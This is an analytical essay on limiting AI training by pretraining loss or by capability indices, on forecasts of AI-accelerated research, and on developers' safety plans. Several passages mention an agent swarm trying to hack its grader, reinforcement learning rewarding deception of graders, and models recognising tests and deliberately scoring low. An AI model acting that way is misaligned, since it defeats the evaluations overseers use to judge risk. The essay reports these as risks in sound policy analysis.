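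Developers can also anticipate when a run will reach a loss limit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, and a developer can measure loss throughout training and stop before the limit. A regulator who relies on capability tests may learn only after a model has been trained that it exceeds a capability limit.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's compute from satellite images and chip sales, but they can't measure loss without the pretrained model and a suitable test set. A loss limit would therefore need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators, so the two companies' proposals are more compatible than the dispute over metrics suggests.

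### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki names four problems with his proposal: losses are hard to compare between companies, they are far removed from practical evaluations, they don't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss all four in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

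Much of the difficulty in comparing losses comes from tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the same 12,000 bytes of code. Model A splits it into 3,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 2,400. Model B splits it into 4,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token, for a total of 2,600. B predicts the code slightly worse, yet a rule against losses below 0.75 per token would forbid B and allow A. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this problem would affect Anthropic, whose tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.279 on its own data and scale. Someone who compared that figure directly with OpenAI's losses would wrongly conclude that a model from 2024 was already far past any limit OpenAI has discussed.

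Measuring loss per byte on a shared test set would remove most of this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily. Contamination would matter less than it does for benchmarks, because training on the test data lowers a model's loss and brings it closer to the cap. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep the data out of training.

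Alternatively, each developer could have a limit set on its own loss scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, accepts that losses may not be comparable between companies at first, because the change in loss between models of one family matters most. This would be quick to set up, but someone would still have to decide which loss at Anthropic is equivalent to 0.75 at OpenAI. If they got it wrong, one company would have to stop long before the other.

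Loss is also far removed from practical evaluations, which is harder to fix. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can conceal its aims or help someone build a weapon. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Nobody can therefore choose a cap by working out which loss is dangerous. At best, developers can set the cap at a loss slightly lower than that of the models they already have experience with.

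The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how far away a given loss is. The table below uses the scaling law with an exponent of 0.17, the middle of the range from the refit of Chinchilla's data. OpenAI's code may have a different exponent, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Assumed floor, E | Increase in effective compute from 0.76 to 0.75 | Increase from 0.75 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
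| 0.60 | 1.5-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.8-fold | 59-fold |

If the loss floor is 0.50, developers could go from a cap at 0.75 to Pachocki's window with one moderately larger run. If it is 0.65, they would need more compute than a gigawatt cluster is likely to add. If it is above 0.70, they could never reach the window. The recent pace suggests that either the floor is low or the pace can't last. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted to OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss falls by 0.05 in about four months. With a floor of 0.60, that drop would take 11 times the effective compute, and growth that fast seems unlikely to continue for long.

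Practical evaluations and the floor both make it hard to know when to impose a limit. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about either problem, because they think the time has already come: alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. An approximate limit is good enough for anyone who agrees. Someone who wants to slow down only when a model is close to being dangerous would need a much better idea of what each loss implies about capability.

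They take the remaining weakness, progress outside pretraining, more seriously. It is also the main subject of Anthropic's reply.

### Kaplan's case for capability

Kaplan, whose article on Anthropic's losses appeared on 4 December, raises three objections to basing limits on loss: it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily make it look worse, and limiting it may push them towards riskier kinds of training.

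OpenAI's own figures strongly support the first objection. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index with almost no change in loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz supports publishing losses but thinks they leave out at least half of what matters.

A cap also reverses the usual incentive by giving developers a reason to make their loss look high, which they could do easily. For example, a developer could make a model with a loss of 0.70 reserve 5% of its probability, at every step, for tokens that never occur in real text. Each correct token would then get 95% of its former probability, which would raise the loss by 0.05, to 0.75. The developer could get the original model back by ignoring the useless tokens when running it.

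Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because the formula takes the logarithm of a probability of zero. An auditor would catch either trick quickly, but subtler versions probably exist. Auditors would have to read the pretraining code, examine the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

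Some cases would be unclear even to an honest company. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because this works better. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction could then get worse while its abilities improved. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be quite unclear whether such changes count as gaming.

Developers can game capability limits too, by testing a model with a poor prompt or a small inference budget, or by training it to fail. If the model is released, users might notice that it does much better than its official score. Capability scores don't have this advantage over pretraining loss when a company uses the model only internally.

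Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining loss could make training riskier, because developers who can't lower the loss any further will put more chips and researchers into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include deceiving the grader, so a cap might produce models that know slightly less but are harder to trust. The swarm in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident tried to hack its grader, which is the kind of behaviour this training could encourage.

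A cap on pretraining loss could push developers further towards reinforcement learning. How much this matters depends on what they would do without a cap. They already spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so the cap would add to a shift that is under way. The cap could also make oversight easier if better pretraining makes models harder to oversee. Pachocki expects models with lower losses to be more aware of when someone is testing or training them, and expects today's main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Nobody has directly compared the risk from more reinforcement learning with the risk from better pretraining. A separate limit on reinforcement learning would reduce the first risk, but it would need its own measure.

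Kaplan would measure what finished models can do rather than their loss. He uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naming it partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained four days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but hadn't named a concrete metric. Anthropic also published its losses, as Mowshowitz had asked.

A limit on such an index could be a fixed number of points a year. Since the first reasoning models, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on the public version, so a limit of 7 would halve the pace. The limit would count gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers would have no incentive to move effort from one to the other.

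But developers would find it harder to comply with such a limit, because they can forecast loss accurately before a large run but not a score on dozens of benchmarks after several stages of training. The score also depends on how evaluators run the model, which differed between the two companies' models in Kaplan's comparison, so a shared limit would need one set of rules and a fixed inference budget. And if models increasingly recognise tests, as Pachocki expects, a low score could mean that a model held back. This is probably less of a problem with a base model's loss, because evaluators calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns and don't ask the model to attempt a task.

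OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, and Anthropic owns the index that Kaplan uses. Rivals would be right to reject either measure as an official standard until an independent party runs it.

### A cap at 0.75

Suppose the leading developers agree not to train a base model with a loss below 0.75 on OpenAI's scale, converted for the others. One of them has a model at 0.76. OpenAI's internal model from November has a lower loss than its best public model and may already be below that limit, so the agreement would also need a rule for existing models.

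The developer can increase effective compute in pretraining by only 30 to 80% before reaching 0.75, according to the earlier table. It can still improve its products in several other ways.

- **Cost:** If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a model at 0.75 takes a third of the compute to train. If the new recipe also gives a smaller model, each copy costs less to run, so the developer can run more of them.
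- **Reinforcement learning:** The developer can keep training the same base model on harder tasks. OpenAI's 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have been entirely legal under a loss cap.
- **Longer reasoning:** With a floor of 0.60, going from 0.75 to 0.70 takes 11 times the effective compute. By Toby Ord's rule of thumb, about 30 times as much inference compute per answer would be worth as much.
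- **Teams of agents:** Nothing in the cap restricts how many copies of a model work together. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved a swarm.
- **Research:** The developer can keep looking for better pretraining methods and save them until the cap rises.

The table compares the cap with the two obvious alternatives, a cap on a capability index and a cap on training compute.

| Improvement | Loss cap at 0.75 | Capability cap | Compute cap |
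|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Restricted | Restricted if scores rise | Restricted |
| Better pretraining recipe, same compute | Restricted | Restricted if scores rise | Free |
| Reinforcement learning | Free | Restricted if scores rise | Restricted only by its FLOP |
| Longer reasoning | Free | Restricted if the tests allow it | Free |
| Larger teams of agents | Free | Restricted if the tests include teams | Free |
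| Lower cost at the same ability | Free | Free | Free |
| Methods saved for later | Free | Free | Free |

The capability cap covers the most rows, but most of that coverage is conditional. Under a combined limit, a developer would stop when it reached either the loss cap or the capability cap. This would catch a better base model even if the tests missed its new abilities, and catch gains from reinforcement learning even if loss stayed the same. Pachocki's wording allows for a combined limit, since he would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". None of the three caps restricts the last two rows, which could matter a lot if companies use cheap copies of their models to do AI research.

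The results of gigawatt-scale runs affect how much the cap would achieve. If returns hold, larger runs would soon take developers past a loss of 0.75, so the cap would slow them considerably and they would give up something valuable. If the scaling law broke at around that loss, the cap would forbid only losses that nobody could reach anyway. In an economic fade, developers might readily accept the cap because they had already decided to spend their chips elsewhere, so easy agreement would be a sign that it restricts very little.

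### Whether a loss limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Besides gaming, they mainly worry that post-training alone might be enough for dangerous progress, and that unused progress would accumulate while the cap is in place.

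Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. This is the most serious way the proposal could fail, because the cap would work only until that researcher existed. They say they don't know how far post-training can go without better pretraining. The question can't be answered from the index scores either, because o3's gains came when developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

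A developer that improves its algorithms for a year without using the improvements builds up what is called an overhang. It can apply them all at once when the cap rises, or when it decides to break the agreement. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime.

At the earlier growth rates, efficiency would improve 3- to 10-fold in a year and the compute available for the largest run would grow fivefold, so effective compute could rise roughly 15- to 50-fold as soon as the cap is lifted. With a floor of 0.60, loss would drop from 0.75 to about 0.68 or 0.69, inside the window where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. With a floor of 0.50, it would drop to between 0.63 and 0.66, below that window. In either case, the developer would make a year's progress in a single training run, with no intermediate models to learn from.

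That alone doesn't make the cap harmful, because without it the developer would have reached the same loss by then or earlier. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit bad on balance only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They also note that developers could raise the cap gradually. The delay is worth having if safety researchers make good use of the year, but it is worth less if they need the intermediate models for their research.

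Other ways of slowing down also create overhangs. If companies move chips from capability research to other work, they can later move them back. If they delay releasing finished models, capable models accumulate inside the company. Larsen and colleagues judge that Pachocki's proposed loss cap creates a slightly smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training can continue. Continued post-training leaves the loss cap incomplete, but it also makes lifting the cap a little less abrupt.

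They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as the training runs. This would shrink the overhang and slow the fall in the cost of reaching the cap, but it would be much harder to check. An evaluator can measure the loss of a finished base model in an afternoon, but can't tell whether a company is still improving its pretraining methods without knowing what its researchers and their AI agents are working on. Westover's related proposal with Sheffield, to restrict all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, requires similar knowledge of what each computing job is for. Embedded evaluators with an employee's access might be able to check either limit at a company that cooperates, but not at one that refuses to let them in, which is why Amodei wants governments to require access.

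Larsen and colleagues would accept the loss cap as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki's post doesn't say who that would be. Larsen and colleagues expect that companies could add restrictions on post-training once they had a working standard, and that this chance outweighs the risk of a weak limit displacing a better one. That seems right if the first agreement includes a date for revising it. Otherwise, the first cap could last a long time, as the EU's experience with its compute threshold suggests.

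## How far should the results move forecasts?

The falling losses of 2026 should move forecasts of AI progress only a little, perhaps by half a year for a milestone five or six years away. Better algorithms could have caused much of the drop, and slower growth in compute would mostly delay milestones. Reports that AI is speeding up AI research are a stronger reason to expect milestones sooner, although the best evidence comes from one company and is mostly secret.

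### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The probabilities in the following example are invented.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives even odds to returns holding and returns fading. OpenAI then reports that its loss has fallen to 0.76. The forecaster thinks a drop like this had a 60% chance if returns hold and a 10% chance if they fade. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the probability that returns hold rises from 50% to 86%.

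But 10% is too low, because better methods also reduce loss. A company could have reached 0.76 even if larger runs were no longer worth their cost. If the forecaster raises the 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the probability that returns hold is only 67%.

Forecasters can learn more by separating an economic fade from a break in the scaling law. If loss were close to its floor, neither more scale nor better methods would have lowered it much, so the drop in loss from better methods is much less likely after a break than after a fade.

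| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the drop | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns hold | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 67% |
| Economic fade | 40% | 35% | 0.14 | 31% |
| Break in the scaling law | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |

The drop nearly rules out a break at the scales tested so far, but an economic fade remains almost as likely as before.

Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, but applying the same ratio again would be a mistake. If better methods spread through the industry, both companies' losses would fall together. Suppose that, given OpenAI's result, Anthropic's result had an 80% chance if returns hold and 70% if they fade. The second likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability that returns hold from 67% to 70%.

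### From growth rates to dates

Effective compute grows 15-fold a year at the growth rates used earlier (5-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency). If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold.

The effect on dates depends on the logarithms of these rates. Growth of 15-fold a year is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and 4.5-fold is 0.65, so the same gain takes 1.8 times as long at the slower rate. A thousandfold gain, for example, would take 4.6 years instead of 2.6.

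| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute growth if compute grows 5-fold | If compute grows 1.5-fold | Time for a fixed gain is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 9.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 15-fold | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 90-fold | 1.3 |

Suppose the forecaster thinks a milestone is 4 years away if returns hold and 7.2 if they fade. At even odds, the average is 5.6 years. Raising the probability that returns hold to 67% shortens the average by about six months, to 5.1 years.

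Even this estimate may exaggerate the effect. If the fade were economic, developers would move chips to reinforcement learning, which could keep capability rising faster than the slower growth rate implies. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because multiplying two separate rates ignores the chance that efficiency gains would slow too if runs stopped growing.

### Nesov's projections to 2031

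Vladimir Nesov, whose guesses about Anthropic's runs were discussed earlier, estimates the size of future pretraining runs from chip specifications and data-centre plans. The annual growth rates in the table are calculated from his totals.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the previous row | Shortfall in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3×10^27 | | None |
| 2028 | 2×10^28 | 3.9-fold | 4.5-fold |
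| 2031 | 2.2×10^29 | 2.2-fold | 15-fold |

The last column compares the data available with the amount that would make the best use of the compute. Developers can repeat their data four or five times, but Nesov still expects a shortage of data to waste some compute. He also expects models to use a smaller share of their parameters for each token by 2028, which should roughly double what they get from a given amount of compute. Combining these effects, he guesses that effective compute will be about 20 times higher in 2028 than in 2026. The gain from 2028 to 2031 is about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale, so progress per year from this source would be less than half as fast.

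He estimates the capability gain from the first step by comparing existing models. The 2028 model might surpass the 2026 one by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Sonnet 4.5. That is a large difference, but Anthropic's models improved that much in about a year, with help from post-training as well as scale.

Nesov expects the slowdown mainly because of money. The cost of a leading training system rose about sixfold in two years, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–35 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as the amount each dollar buys, which he puts at 2.2-fold every two years. That is about 1.5-fold a year, the slower rate in the calculation above.

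Nesov first expected this slowdown between 2027 and 2029, then moved it to after 2028 as plans for newer Nvidia and Google chips became clearer. It could come later still if AI companies start earning around a trillion dollars a year. The projections leave out sudden algorithmic advances, which he says could happen at any time. The slowdown would come too late to affect forecasts that place a milestone in 2027.

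### Greenblatt's longer timelines

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast the other way in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought very fast progress that year was plausible, perhaps enough for models to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models, including GPT-5, with much more compute than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jumps. METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, but this was still well short of the progress he had thought possible.

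He therefore lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development before 2028. In the version of the post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he wrote that most routes to automation by then would need a large breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

The lack of a large jump was weaker evidence of fading returns to pretraining than it seemed. GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5, so forecasters should not have expected a large jump even if those returns were holding. Greenblatt's update made more sense as a response to the expanded reinforcement learning, which companies had actually tried.

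Since then, AI has apparently accelerated research by more than Greenblatt expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

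Most of the public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

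Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos having brought a single jump while the underlying pace stayed the same. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is much more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports. This counts against an explanation in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which speculated that Mythos Preview used around 10^27 FLOP. If that was above Anthropic's own trend, the jump might be temporary. METR saw the company's compute data, so its conclusion deserves more weight than an outside estimate.

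Outsiders can't check METR's guess of 80%. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work and reported that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, which suggests a fairly open process. But forecasters who use the 80% still have to rely on METR's judgement.

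### How AI research could replace compute growth

Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the pace of progress then requires effective compute to grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If compute itself still grows 5-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 45-fold, up from 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress has to be about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same argument with somewhat different growth rates and gets 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

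The next step is from algorithms to the labour that produces them. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to be increasing Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

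Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports may be too high. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The result also depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress scales with the square root of labour. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold would take 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said in advance that a true fourfold acceleration of all employees' work would radically shorten its author's timelines. METR's findings would meet that threshold under Cotra's assumptions,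 but might fall just short with the higher exponent.

Under Cotra's formula, progress could also continue after compute growth slows. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve tenfold a year to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.1 times the threefold rate, and it would take 4.4 times the labour. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has more than that. If so, its models could keep improving at the old pace even if its training runs grew much more slowly.

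Experiments are the main obstacle, because they use the same chips. A company with half the experiment compute it would otherwise have had needs twice the labour to produce the same research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, when AI labour is abundant and every new idea has to wait for chips. Davidson therefore updates strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point.

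### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has also measured how its staff use AI. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

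OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

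A 46% success rate does not convert directly into a speed-up. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and humans did the rest as before, research labour would be about 1.9 times (1/0.54) as productive, and by Cotra's formula algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work, or larger, because agents can run many experiments that people would not have had time for.

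Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains are very recent or he was using a looser standard.

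Google's result should make forecasters cautious about applying Anthropic's figure to the whole industry. It fits the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR obtained when it included other developers. The date of the first automated researcher, though, depends more on the fastest company than on the average one.

### Did each company speed up only once?

nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, offers a less dramatic explanation. If reinforcement learning was the cause both times, Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 may be the same kind of change that OpenAI went through in 2024, and forecasters should not expect another doubling soon.

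The faster pace might not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. But it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

METR partly agrees with this. It says factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast a year later. The two accounts therefore disagree most about 2027. A one-off gain from reinforcement learning should fade as that training becomes a large part of the compute budget, while the gain from AI assistance should grow as the models improve. The published index scores fit both accounts so far, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance.

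### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to reduce the pace further, leaving aside any help from AI.

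In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Their August forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was only slightly earlier than April's.

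METR's assessment caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that level, a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose its AI researchers. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

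Their main method amounts to a Bayesian update. They generate many possible futures with their model and keep those in which AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, as METR's figures imply. They compare the result with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, given a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
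| Trend in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported gains in labour | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, much of it from the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company's index or its employees' reports overstate the gains, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

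Treating 1.7 as a known value is also risky, because METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. To illustrate with an invented number, suppose METR's report was ten times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. A 4% prior, or odds of 1 to 24, would then become odds of 10 to 24, or about 29%. Forecasters can reasonably go higher if they think the August model was badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might have been. But those forecasters would also have less reason to trust the model's date of February 2027.

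Under these forecasts, the result of a gigawatt run hardly changes when a milestone arrives. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, effective compute grows 225-fold a year in the earlier example. Cutting compute growth from 5-fold to 1.5-fold would reduce that to about 68-fold, so a milestone one year away would arrive three to four months later. The delay would be longer if experiments ran short of chips. It would also be longer if METR has overestimated AI's contribution, since more of the progress would then depend on compute.

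## How should developers' safety plans change?

The results of gigawatt-scale runs should change developers' safety plans less than they change compute laws, because the leading companies' plans already depend mainly on what models can do. The results mostly affect when developers need to prepare and test. If returns hold, one long run could produce a large jump in capability, so a developer has to finish much of its preparation before the run starts. If returns fade, capability will increase in small steps throughout the year, and developers will need to test more often and examine reinforcement learning more closely.

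### What triggers action today

Anthropic used to tie testing partly to compute. Its 2024 safety policy required it to reassess its models thoroughly after effective compute rose fourfold or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. At the 15-fold annual growth used earlier, a fourfold rise takes about six months, so Anthropic would have reached both limits at about the same time. If effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, the fourfold rise would take 11 months and the time limit would come first.

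The time limit was originally three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days late. Anthropic doubled the limit to six months because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

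- It releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days.

Anthropic ties stronger safeguards to four capability thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that people trust widely enough for sabotage to be possible. The fourth, automated research and development, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

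Anthropic can also act on a forecast. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

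Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI covers legal compute thresholds in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing an upcoming model called Astra and could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, and without waiting for proof that it was dangerous, OpenAI strengthened protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters), monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused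 internal work that did not meet the new security rules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, similarly identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and the company aims to detect them throughout a model's life. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the framework's higher security standard but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

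### Preparing for one large run

Suppose returns hold and a developer starts the 90-day gigawatt run described earlier, having trained its best model so far with 3×10^26 FLOP. The cluster performs about 3.8×10^25 FLOP a day. The table compares the new run with the old model, first assuming the new run uses the same methods and then assuming its methods are three times as efficient.

| Day of the run | Training compute so far (FLOP) | Effective compute relative to the old model, same methods | With methods three times as efficient |
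|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1×10^26 | 0.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 3×10^26 | 1 time | 3 times |
| 32 | 1.2×10^27 | 4 times | 12 times |
| 90 | 3.4×10^27 | 11 times | 34 times |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. An early checkpoint would perform worse than these figures imply, because developers usually make large adjustments to the parameters for most of a run and smaller ones near the end, when loss drops noticeably. But someone who stole the checkpoint could do that last part with a little more training. The weights might therefore be worth stealing by the second week, so developers need to have security in place when training starts.

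Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the delay. The company may extend it in January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

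A pretraining cluster is easier to protect than one that serves customers, because little data needs to leave it. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, which a thief could copy in 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Limiting all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would increase that to nine days, giving the developer much more time to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying out a disk, so the developer also has to restrict physical access and require several people to approve any use of the weights.

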